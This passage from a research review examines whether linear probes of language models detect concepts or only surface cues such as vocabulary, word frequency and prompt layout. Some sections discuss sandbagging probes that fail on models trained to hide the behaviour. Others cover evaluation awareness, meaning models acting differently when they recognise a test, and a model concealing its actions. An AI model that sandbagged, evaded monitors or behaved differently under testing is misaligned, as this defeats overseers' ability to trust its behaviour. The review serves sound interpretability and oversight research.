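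Barenholtz also extracted activations from Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, and scored everything on the same held-out names. R² is the share of variation that a probe explains. The table also includes a baseline that uses no representation, which Barenholtz calls an oracle. It always predicts the average for a place's true country or a figure's true century.

| | R² for latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries | R² for year of death | Correlation within centuries |
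|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Oracle | 0.96 / 0.97 | none | 1.00 | none |

Averaged static word vectors explain about half the variation, without a language model processing the name. Llama-2-7B's own input vectors, averaged over a name's tokens, do about as well. Gurnee and Tegmark began probing at the first layer, so their results could not show how much was already decodable from the input vectors.

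To find which words carry information about location, Barenholtz looked for those whose vectors are closest to the names of places in a given part of the world. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings like "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places are closer to American universities like Purdue. The words closest to names of places in the far south include "mozambican" and "dengue". Some of these words correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, though none of them is a coordinate.

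The language models are clearly better, and Barenholtz argues that most of their advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every representation orders items poorly. Richer word associations could produce this pattern, because places in one country share a language and institutions.

A blurred map would also produce this result. Llama-2-7B's median error was about 760 km on the places for which Barenholtz reports it, more than the distance from centre to border in most countries. Its median error for dates of death was 95 years. A probe with errors this large can hardly order people within a century, even if the model has a timeline. We can therefore learn little from the correlations within groups about what kind of representation the probe uses.

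Barenholtz has a better test of the fine detail. He removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country (residualising). A new probe on the remainder had an R² of almost zero, but ordered places *within* countries better than the original probe, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama-2-7B. Removing what the static vectors could still predict lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore holds information about location within countries that can't be predicted linearly from averaged word vectors.

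### Vectors for the right Paris

Part of the models' advantage could come from linking a name to a particular place or person. To test this, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and every method did better on the items that had one.

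| | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on places by R² and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on years of death by the same measure. However, Pythia's median error on places is half that of the entity vectors. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia can be closer for a typical place and still have a similar R² if it makes some very large mistakes.

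The comparison also favors the static vectors, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each vector already stands for one identified place, and the vectors were learned from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the data set. The comparison therefore shows only that fixed associations can support this much decoding. It is also debatable whether these associations are superficial, because a vector that associates Lyon with France, the Rhône and nearby towns contains much of what people know about where Lyon is.

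An activation in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, while the test set has 273 countries. If the activations reveal the country, a probe trained on examples from the same countries can learn separate coordinates for each one, even if the model has no map. Barenholtz ruled this out by training on four continents and testing on the fifth.

All the representations did worse than guessing the average, with R² between −0.94 and −0.22 for the word vectors and the language models, and values of −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors. With the Americas held out, the median error in longitude was above 140 degrees for every representation whose errors Barenholtz lists by continent. When he held out periods of history, the language models did slightly better than the static vectors. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for GloVe, Word2Vec and the entity vectors.

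This is the paper's strongest evidence against reading the original result as a world map, but it is not conclusive. Apart from some Pacific islands, the other continents have almost no places at the longitudes of the Americas, so a linear probe has little data to fit there. A linear probe would also fail on a map that is curved in activation space.

### Stories that never name the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues wanted their emotion vectors to represent emotions rather than the words for them, so they told Claude, which wrote the stories, not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. Claude had to convey the emotion through what the characters did, thought, said and sensed.

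The ban removes one group of words but leaves all the others that usually appear with them. In one of the stories about desperation, a man faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. "Desperate" often occurs near words for such things, so its static vector resembles theirs.

Barenholtz tested how well a story's emotion can be decoded from its words alone. The original stories are not public, so he used a replication by Ogunlana, in which a small Qwen model followed the same instructions to write stories about 12 emotions on 100 topics. Removing unusable texts, nearly all of which named the emotion, left 709 stories. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of each story's words, built a difference-of-means direction for each emotion, and tested it on 25 topics not used in training.

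The directions separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the static embedding. They assigned 41% to 51% of the stories to the right emotion, where always choosing the most frequent one would be right 11% of the time. Even a direction made from the emotion word's own vector, without any stories, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. Comments by real people gave a similar result. On a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, the AUC was 0.79 to 0.82, and it fell by only about 0.01 when Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym. (He found comparable AUCs for sentences about pain.)

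So banning the emotion word doesn't rule out a lexical explanation, and neither does success on new topics. The experiment is weaker evidence about Claude's own vectors, because Barenholtz used different stories by a different writer. He also reports no language model's score on those stories, so we don't know how large a model's advantage on this task is.

Another check by Sofroniew and colleagues has the same weakness as the ban. They ran their vectors over a large collection of documents and found that each vector responded most strongly to passages about its emotion, but those passages would also contain the emotion's usual vocabulary.

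Their graded scenarios are much harder to explain by vocabulary. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the size of the dose changes. As it rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before Claude's reply and the "calm" vector less so. An average of static word vectors would barely move, and there is no reason to expect it to move from calm towards fear. A vector that responded to large numbers could also pass this test, but scenarios in which a larger number is safer would rule that out.

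Even then, it would be unclear whether the vector tracks fear or danger. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the emotion vectors may reflect kinds of situation, such as running out of options, which people happen to describe in emotional language. A larger dose makes the situation more dangerous and fear more fitting, so keeping the wording constant does not separate the two. Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors in cases where Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, concealed what it had done, and where another method found activity related to strategic manipulation. If the vectors' activity did not change in these cases, they would be missing something important about the situation.

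### Deleting the telling words

A text baseline shows how well a concept can be decoded from words alone, but not whether a particular probe relies on those words. Deleting the most informative words tests whether it does. *The Illusion of Intent* applied this test to probes that detect malicious requests to AI agents, and their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models.

This shows that the probes relied heavily on the deleted words, but other differences between malicious and harmless requests may have remained. An AUC below 0.10 means that the probe now ranks harmless requests above malicious ones more than 90% of the time, so reversing its scores would give an AUC above 0.90.

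A reversal like this can happen easily. Suppose the cue words in a malicious request add 5 to its score and the remaining words subtract 1, while harmless requests score 0. Malicious requests then score 4, which already separates them from harmless ones, so training need not correct the negative part. Deleting the cue words lowers the malicious requests' score to −1, and the AUC falls from 1 to 0. The remaining words still separate the two classes perfectly, but in the opposite direction. Testing whether the model represents intent without the cue words would require training a new probe on the shortened texts and then ruling out that it relies on another artefact.

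Deleting words can also change the correct label. A request for help building a bomb is no longer clearly malicious without the word "bomb". *The Illusion of Intent* also makes a cleaner comparison, using pairs of malicious and harmless requests that share their vocabulary. Ordinary probes had trouble with these pairs too, but probes trained on such pairs did substantially better in a small pilot study.

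The words that reveal a concept are sometimes in the instructions or in the model's own reasoning. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* studies probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. For example, a system prompt may tell the model to perform badly, or the model may write that it intends to. Filtering out such text lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

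The study also trained models to behave in these ways without ever mentioning the behaviour. On these models, the AUC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. An AUC of 0.51 is close to guessing, unlike the reversed ranking for malicious requests. The sandbagging probe had apparently learned to find statements about sandbagging. The models may still represent the behaviour along another direction, but a monitor built on this probe would miss it.

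### What a strong word baseline implies

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model represents emotions in a way that goes beyond word associations, and that a probe would succeed 95% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it does not. After a successful probe, the probability that the model has such a representation is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. Then we learn that averaged word vectors succeed at the same task. Success without such a representation no longer seems unlikely, so we raise the 10% to 90%. The probability falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

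Given the word baseline, the probe's success is almost no evidence that the model has a rich representation of emotions, so the probability we assign to that returns to 50%. The baseline is not a reason to go lower, because a model with such a representation would also have to infer the emotions from the words of the story.

Sometimes vocabulary is part of the concept being probed, not a confound. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four models for what a user's request requires, including whether it would change something in the outside world. They labelled this strictly by the verb, so "find a hotel" does not count as a change even if the user means to book one later. A classifier that learns the verb "book" has therefore learned part of the definition, so its success doesn't count against the probe.

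For all their labels, including this one, Choo and colleagues also tested requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. They trained probes and text baselines on the same 1,600 requests, then tested both on 220 misleading ones. One of these requests says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model must look up live data, but the request already gives the number. On these 220 requests, the probes for all four models beat the best text baseline by 20 to 24 points.

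This is better evidence than a high score on ordinary requests, because a probe that relied on the obvious cue would get the answer wrong. The comparison somewhat favours the language models. GPT-5 wrote the requests, and Choo and colleagues kept only those that passed an independent labelling check by another language model, which may have removed requests that language models find hard. Their baselines were TF-IDF, character n-grams and sentence embeddings, so we don't know how averaged static word vectors would have done.

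## Word frequency: when a direction separates common words from rare ones

If the texts about a concept use rarer words than the comparison texts, a probe can tell the two apart by word frequency alone. Words with unrelated meanings can be equally rare, so the probe will also succeed on new words if the same frequency difference holds for them. Averaged static word vectors don't reliably show whether this has happened, because they encode frequency as well as meaning.

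### Why language models encode frequency

Without any context, the best way to predict the next token is to go by how often each token occurs. A language model scores every token v by comparing its last activation h with a learned output vector w(v):

score(v) = h·w(v)

As *Learning to Read Out* describes, each training example pulls the output vector of the correct token towards the hidden state h and pushes all the others away from it. Common tokens are often correct and rare tokens almost never are, so the output vectors of common and rare tokens move apart.

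Frequency is also one of the first things a model learns. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) measured surprisal in the small open model Pythia-70M during training. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word in context. After 128 training steps, it had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the word's rarity in the data seen so far. The correlation later settled at about 0.60, presumably because the model learned to use context.

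The input vectors reflect frequency for a different reason. Training usually changes a token's input vector only when the token appears in the text. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) tracked these vectors in Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B. Among the thousand most common words, only the top hundred lost all trace of their random starting positions. Words of similar frequency rank kept moving closer together throughout training, long after similarities in meaning had settled. Papadimitriou and Prince could not fully separate frequency from grammatical role, since the most common words are mostly function words like "the" and "of".

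In open models of very different sizes, a linear regression on the token vectors typically predicts log frequency with a correlation of around 0.9. Tokens therefore run from rare to common along one direction, which a probe can learn.

### From static vectors to later layers

The cleanest causal evidence comes from *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (Wilson and Schakel, 2015), which studied static vectors from Word2Vec. For each of several words, such as "squad" and "lawsuit", Wilson and Schakel replaced every occurrence in a copy of Wikipedia with one of a series of invented words. The first invented word replaced about half the occurrences, the second a quarter, and so on, so the words in a series had the same contexts and differed only in frequency. The more frequent words still had longer vectors, and the direction of the vectors shifted gradually with frequency. For a probe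 to detect frequency from direction, different words would also need to shift in a similar way. Wilson and Schakel cite another 2015 study in which a classifier recognised very rare words from the direction of their vectors.

In later models, each occurrence of a word has its own activation. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, examined BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained a probe on one occurrence of each of 1,000 words and tested whether it could recognise further occurrences. Its error rate was 3% for words that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in BERT's training data, but 40% for words that appeared more than 10 million times. The activations of common words were also more spread out. The radius of the smallest sphere around ten occurrences of a word had a correlation of 0.63 with log frequency. Rare words are therefore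 easier for a probe to memorise, which gives it another way to separate the classes when one contains more rare words.

The influence of frequency fades with depth, at least in models of BERT's generation. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured how unusual each token's activation was compared with activations from ordinary text. In the lower layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, rare tokens lay at the edge of the distribution and common ones near its centre. This correlation with frequency weakened in higher layers and eventually disappeared in XLNet.

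Moving a probe to a higher layer therefore helps but may not be enough, because these measurements concern only the current token's frequency. A model that writes from left to right also has to predict the next token, and *Learning to Read Out* trains probes that read the next token's frequency class from the final activations of small models. A probe on the last token before a rare word could therefore detect that the word is rare before it appears in the text.

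### Two word lists

Researchers often measure word frequency on the logarithmic Zipf scale. A word at Zipf 3 occurs about once per million words, and each additional point is a tenfold increase in frequency (White and Arase, 2026, *FreqBLiMP*).

Suppose we want a direction for medical vocabulary and have 500 medical terms and 500 everyday words. Zipf values are normally distributed in both lists with a standard deviation of 0.6, but the mean is 3.0 for medical terms and 4.4 for everyday words, so a typical everyday word is 25 times as common as a typical medical term. Suppose also that the activations contain nothing about medicine, and that one coordinate equals the word's Zipf value.

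The difference of means then points along the frequency coordinate. Its AUC is the chance that a random medical term is rarer than a random everyday word:

AUC = Φ(1.4 / (0.6 × √2)) = 0.95

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Testing on held-out words from the same lists would not lower this score, but the supposed medical direction would rank "bassoon" as more medical than "blood".

Momen, Zarrieß and two colleagues found that people tend to rate a metaphor as more novel when the word has higher surprisal, meaning that a language model gives it a lower probability. Momen and Zarrieß later compared surprisal with word frequency on 15,155 metaphorical words, 353 of which raters had judged to be novel. Frequency alone identified the novel ones with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for surprisal from the fully trained Pythia-70M. The model's surprisal came close to frequency's AUC only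 at training step 128, when surprisal was almost a measure of frequency.

Their correlations allow a rough estimate of what surprisal adds. If s is surprisal, n is novelty and f is rarity, the correlation between s and n with f held constant is

(r_sn − r_sf × r_nf) / √((1 − r_sf²)(1 − r_nf²))

At the end of training, r_sn is 0.45, r_sf is about 0.60 and r_nf is 0.63, which gives a partial correlation of 0.12. At step 128, r_sn is 0.62 and r_sf is 0.95, which gives about 0.09. Controlling for frequency therefore removes surprisal's advantage at step 128 and leaves little of its relation to novelty at either point. But people may find a metaphor novel partly because the word is rare, in which case controlling for frequency also removes part of what they were rating.

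### A classifier that knows only frequency

The simplest control is to predict the label from log frequency alone. In the medical example this gives an AUC of 0.95, so a probe could reach 0.95 without using any information about medicine. The classifier should be nonlinear, because a linear one would miss the difference if the concept list contained both very common and very rare words and the comparison list fell in between.

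*Learning to Read Out* controls for other token properties as well as frequency. It probes the output vectors of Pythia-160M for 35 categories of words, such as names of animals, and compares the results with those of a probe given only each token's frequency, length and similar properties. Early in training, these properties alone predicted some categories well. From step 512 onwards, the probes on the output vectors had higher median accuracy.

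The paper also trains probes to recognise random sets of tokens that resemble each category in these properties. If a probe could recognise a random set as easily as it recognises animals, its success with animals would be little evidence that it detects meaning. By step 1,000, the probes for all 35 categories did better than at least 95% of the probes for their random counterparts.

Like any text baseline, this one cannot show whether the probe itself uses frequency, so the next step is to change the data.

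### Matching words on frequency

Matching keeps only words that have a counterpart of about the same frequency in the other list. In the medical example, only about 120 of the 500 words in each list have one. These words come from the common end of the medical list and the rare end of the everyday list, so a result for them may not hold for typical medical terms.

Researchers can test the original probe on the matched words to see whether it relied on frequency. In the example, its AUC would fall to 0.5. They can also train a new probe on the matched words to see whether it can read the concept without relying on frequency.

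Words matched on Zipf value can still differ in how many tokens they have, and the count depends on the model. White and Arase note that rare words tend to split into more pieces. BERT, for instance, splits "intermission" into "inter" and "mission". A probe on the last token would then read the common fragment "mission", while an average over tokens would mix the two pieces.

Keeping only single-token words avoids this but shrinks the list again. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) used 261 nouns, balanced on Zipf frequency and concreteness, to study how repeating a word in a prompt changes a model's predictions. Between 182 and 258 of the nouns were single tokens, depending on the model, and only about 168 were single tokens in every model. The restriction also removes the rarest words first, which is a problem if the study is about rare words.

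Another approach is to keep every word but subtract each token's mean activation from all its occurrences. Li and Kim (2026) did this in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* so that their probes would detect grammatical errors without relying on which token was present. The subtraction removes both the token's identity and its own frequency. But for whole sentences they probe the final punctuation mark, and subtracting that mark's mean does not remove the information about earlier words in its activation. If the ungrammatical sentences contained rarer words, the activations could still reflect that difference.

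Li and Kim partly address this problem with another check. In some pairs, they know at which word one sentence becomes ungrammatical. Probes on the token just before that word scored within 3 percentage points of probes with shuffled labels, so the earlier words in those pairs did not reveal which sentence was ungrammatical. The critical word could still differ in frequency.

### Frequency as a covariate

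A covariate is a variable that an analysis includes so that it can estimate the effect of another variable separately. Here, the experimenter fits

probe score = a + b × label + c × log frequency

and checks whether b is still different from zero. This keeps all the words. Wang entered Zipf frequency as a covariate even though the nouns were already balanced on it. It had a small but reliable effect, while the choice of model and sentence frame explained about 60 times as much.

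The formula can mislead because it assumes a straight-line relation between frequency and score. Suppose the probe in the medical example gives a score of 1 to every word below Zipf 3.7 and 0 to every other word. The average score is then 0.88 for medical terms and 0.12 for everyday words, a difference of 0.76. The straight line attributes only 0.47 of this 0.76 to frequency, which leaves 0.29 for b. The regression would show a sizeable effect of medical meaning even though the score depends only on frequency. Fitting a curve, or a separate level for each range of frequencies, would reduce the error.

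When the two lists barely overlap in frequency, the regression also estimates scores for medical terms at frequencies where there are hardly any medical terms. Using frequency as a covariate can hide this lack of data, which matching would make obvious.

### Testing within frequency bands

Bands make no assumption about the shape of the relation. The experimenter divides the words by frequency and computes the AUC separately in each band. The difficulty is choosing the width, as the medical example shows:

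| Zipf values included | Words left in each list | How much more common the everyday words still are |
|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 25 times |
| 3.2 to 4.2 | 173 | 1.9 times |
| 3.575 to 3.825 | 42 | 1.05 times |

In a wide frequency band, the medical terms still cluster at the rare end and the everyday words at the common end. Narrowing the band almost removes this difference in frequency, but an AUC computed from only 42 words per list is imprecise.

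Unlike matching, frequency bands also let researchers test whether something found at one frequency works at another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this for circuits, which are small sets of connections inside a model that are enough to perform a task. The researchers had five Pythia models copy a token from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words, using words from four frequency bands, and found the circuit automatically each time.

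The circuits for different frequency bands differed in structure, but these differences were poor evidence of different computations. Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found in only one band to the core that all bands shared, those connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own.

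The same test works for probes. A concept direction trained on common words should also separate the classes among rare words, as long as both the common and the rare words include examples of each class.

This study also shows how much data careful controls can remove. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with 26,863 single-token words. After they removed capitalised words and matched the frequency bands for word length, 703 words remained in each of four bands. A fifth band, for the rarest words, had only 97 lowercase words, so they analysed it separately.

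### Which counts?

All of these controls need word counts, ideally from the model's own training data. Most developers do not publish that data, so researchers usually rely on general collections such as wordfreq, which combines counts from several kinds of English text. These counts will not match the training data of a model trained heavily on code or other languages.

General counts work well on average. White and Arase used them to build sentences from common, rare and very rare words, and every base model they tested gave steadily lower probability to the sentences as the words became rarer. Momen and Zarrieß compared wordfreq with counts from Pythia's actual training data. Surprisal followed the training counts slightly more closely (a correlation of up to 0.61, against 0.57), but wordfreq was a slightly better match for human novelty ratings.

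Even small errors in the frequency values can undermine matching, though. Suppose that a quarter of the variance in Zipf values within each of our lists is error and does not reflect how common the words were in the model's training data. Take a medical term and an everyday word that both have a listed value of 3.7. The best estimate of each word's true value is closer to the mean of its own list, at about 3.5 for the medical term and 3.9 for the everyday word. The everyday word would then be about 2.2 times as common in the training data. Adding more words would not average out this error, because it goes in the same direction for every pair.

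### When rarity hides a real concept

Word frequency can let a probe succeed without detecting the concept. It can also make a probe fail when the model has the relevant knowledge, because the model may not represent rarely mentioned things along a straight line.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as a country's largest city. For each relation, they looked for a single linear formula that turns the activation for the subject ("France") into the activation from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). They tested the formula by using it to edit the subject's activation and counting how often the model's answer changed to the intended one.

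The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. Counts of the subjects or objects alone were less predictive. Average success exceeded 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose training could be followed, it made little difference whether a relation reached this frequency early or late.

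These thresholds are averages over about two dozen relations, and some relations below them also had good linear formulas. Nobody changed the counts experimentally, so frequently mentioned relations might be easier to represent for other reasons as well. The thresholds are for formulas that represent facts and do not carry over directly to a probe for something like pain.

A failed linear test is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples, but the linear edit worked only 44% of the time.

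Rare words reduce models' accuracy more on some grammatical tests than on others. White and Arase tested whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one when both use words of similar frequency. Moving from common to very rare words lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The losses were largest where the answer depended on facts about a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object. Accuracy stayed steady where a visible word ending gave the answer.

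If an experimenter matches the classes by choosing rare words for both, a probe may fail either because it only detects frequency or because the model never learned a linear representation of the concept for those words. Testing the probe on common words too can distinguish these explanations. A probe that only detects frequency should have an AUC of about 0.5 in every narrow frequency band, common or rare. If the model learned the concept but represents it poorly for rare words, the probe should work in the common bands and get worse in the rare ones.

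## Prompt format and wording: does the probe detect a test, or the look of one?

Tests of language models rarely look like ordinary requests. Many are multiple-choice questions with lettered options, while a real user might paste in an email and ask for a more polite version. A probe trained to separate tests from ordinary use can therefore succeed by detecting the layout of the prompt.

This is a problem for research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use (usually called deployment). A model that recognises safety tests could behave well in them and differently elsewhere. Researchers can ask a model whether it is being tested, but the question suggests that it is. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Probes seem to avoid both problems.

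### An early probe

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such a probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation, and gave each one two opposite answers. They used the difference between the mean activations on the two answers as the probe's direction. They computed this direction at all 80 layers and scored it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labelled as testing and half as deployment.

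The probe at the best layer had an AUC of 0.816. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than simply exploiting spurious correlations.

But length and special characters are weak baselines, because neither captures vocabulary. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.993 on the same 400 prompts. The test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions with words like "choices" and "would", while the deployment prompts are real requests with words like "write" and "me". The word classifier was trained on the labels of these prompts and Nguyen's probe was not, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, a high score on this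 data set doesn't show whether a probe detects tests or multiple-choice questions. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that maths questions from real users produced test-like activations when the questions resembled benchmark problems.

### Four combinations of format and purpose

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to separate a prompt's format from its purpose:

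| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests, rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT requests |

MMLU is a standard test of knowledge, ARC of science and GSM8K of arithmetic. MuTual tests reasoning about dialogues, and ShareGPT is a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. It was instructed not to present them as a test.

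The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT requests. To stop a probe from using this difference, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT requests for each bin. This left 1,076 texts of each kind with similar lengths.

The rewriting introduced another artefact because DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer, which real benchmark questions leave blank. Probes classed 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the leaked answers had masked part of the effect of format.

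Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned only from benchmark questions and unaltered ShareGPT requests, so format and purpose always coincided in its training data. The paired probe learned from all four kinds of text. At layer 24, they classed these percentages as tests:

| | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT requests | Rewritten ShareGPT requests |
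|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | test | test | ordinary use | ordinary use |
| Standard probe | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired probe | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The other layers gave similar results. The standard probe classed nearly all the requests rewritten in the benchmark layout as tests, although their content came from ordinary users. When DeepSeek-V3 made the requests formal and academic without changing their layout, the probe classed almost none of them as tests. It was therefore responding to the benchmark layout, not to a formal tone.

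The standard probe's 0.0% on MuTual is weaker evidence against the probe, because each of the MuTual texts used here is only the first line of a conversation, without the reasoning problem that normally follows. Nothing in that line indicates a test, so even a perfect detector of tests should miss it.

### Does paired training fix the probe?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, but both kinds of ordinary-use text come from ShareGPT and both kinds of test come from other collections. A probe that detected only whether a text came from ShareGPT, rewritten or not, would classify every text correctly, including the held-out ones.

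The paired probe's perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. If an opening line contains no sign of a test, the probe must have relied on something else, such as style. Length may have helped too, because Devbunova matched it only between the benchmark questions and the unaltered ShareGPT requests. The MuTual lines are shorter than those requests, and the rewritten requests are slightly longer than the benchmark questions, so the tests tend to be shorter in both formats.

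On prompts from new sources, the paired probe did no better than the standard one. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. This result is ambiguous because these prompts resemble harmful requests from users, so the model may not represent them as tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked models directly whether Devbunova's prompts were tests. The best of 32 model runs had an AUC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on chat transcripts in which format could still reveal the purpose. A model can represent more than it reports, but when its answers are at chance and a probe is almost perfect, the probe may be using information unrelated to tests.

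Nayan and colleagues also built probes from separate contrast pairs and applied them to Devbunova's prompts. Across ten Gemma models, the best layers had AUCs between 0.63 and 0.75, and the average over all layers was about 0.51. Devbunova used different models, but the large drop fits the idea that the paired probe succeeded in large part because it was trained on the same sources.

A better test would be to train the paired probe as before, then apply it to benchmarks and user requests from new collections, with the user requests again in both formats. If the probe relied on recognising ShareGPT, its accuracy should fall.

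### Rewrites that leave the question alone

Nayan and colleagues report that another probe did keep working when the prompt format changed. They made three altered versions of the SAD prompts. One asked for the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and mentioned that the reasoning would be evaluated. Another began by telling the model that it was being tested. The last added a warning that training would modify an AI whose answers were not helpful and harmless enough.

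Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy at telling tests from deployment fell from 57.5% on the original prompts to 33.8% on the last version. A logistic-regression probe trained on the originals still had an AUC of at least 0.98 on every version. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the changes disrupt the model's answers but not its internal representation, which they describe as independent of format.

But each version adds the same text to every prompt and leaves the original question unchanged. Noël's word classifier already separated the classes almost perfectly using the words of that question, so a probe that relies on those words would also stay accurate across the versions. Devbunova's rewrites are a harder test because they change the layout of the request itself.

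The labels also explain part of the fall in accuracy. When Gemma was told it was being tested, it classed 42 percentage points more of the prompts as tests. That is a reasonable response, but under the labels it is a mistake for every deployment prompt. The probe's AUC can't show whether the statement affected the probe's scores too, because AUC would not change if the added text raised every score equally.

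### One task in 36 framings

Noël avoided the problem of different sources by keeping the task text the same and changing only the description around it. Six framings presented the task as a test, for example as part of a trial in which supervisors watch for misconduct. Six others presented it as ordinary use, such as a private chat or one step of a longer job. Each of the 36 pairs of one test framing and one ordinary framing gives one difference-of-means direction per model.

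If these directions represented whether the model was being tested, they should change little with the wording. Noël compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37.

About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the test framing and 32% to the deployment framing. Given these shares, two directions that share neither framing should have a cosine similarity of about 0.27, or an angle of 74 degrees. Averaging all 36 directions would raise the common share to about 70%. That average would be a better candidate for a concept direction, though it could still reflect words that many of the framings share, such as those about monitoring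 and grading.

### How wording can reverse a trend

The choice of framing also affects claims about which models are more aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probe scores rise with model size across 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such trend. As model size increased, the AUC rose, fell and partly recovered in Qwen 2.5, and fell steadily from 0.756 to 0.586 in Gemma 2.

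Noël scored the 36 directions on the SAD prompts by the usual measure in this field. It takes the layer whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 and reports the distance, so a reversed ranking counts as much as a correct one. The table shows the results for four Qwen2.5 models with the same test framing, a monitored trial, and three different deployment framings:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
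|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative values.

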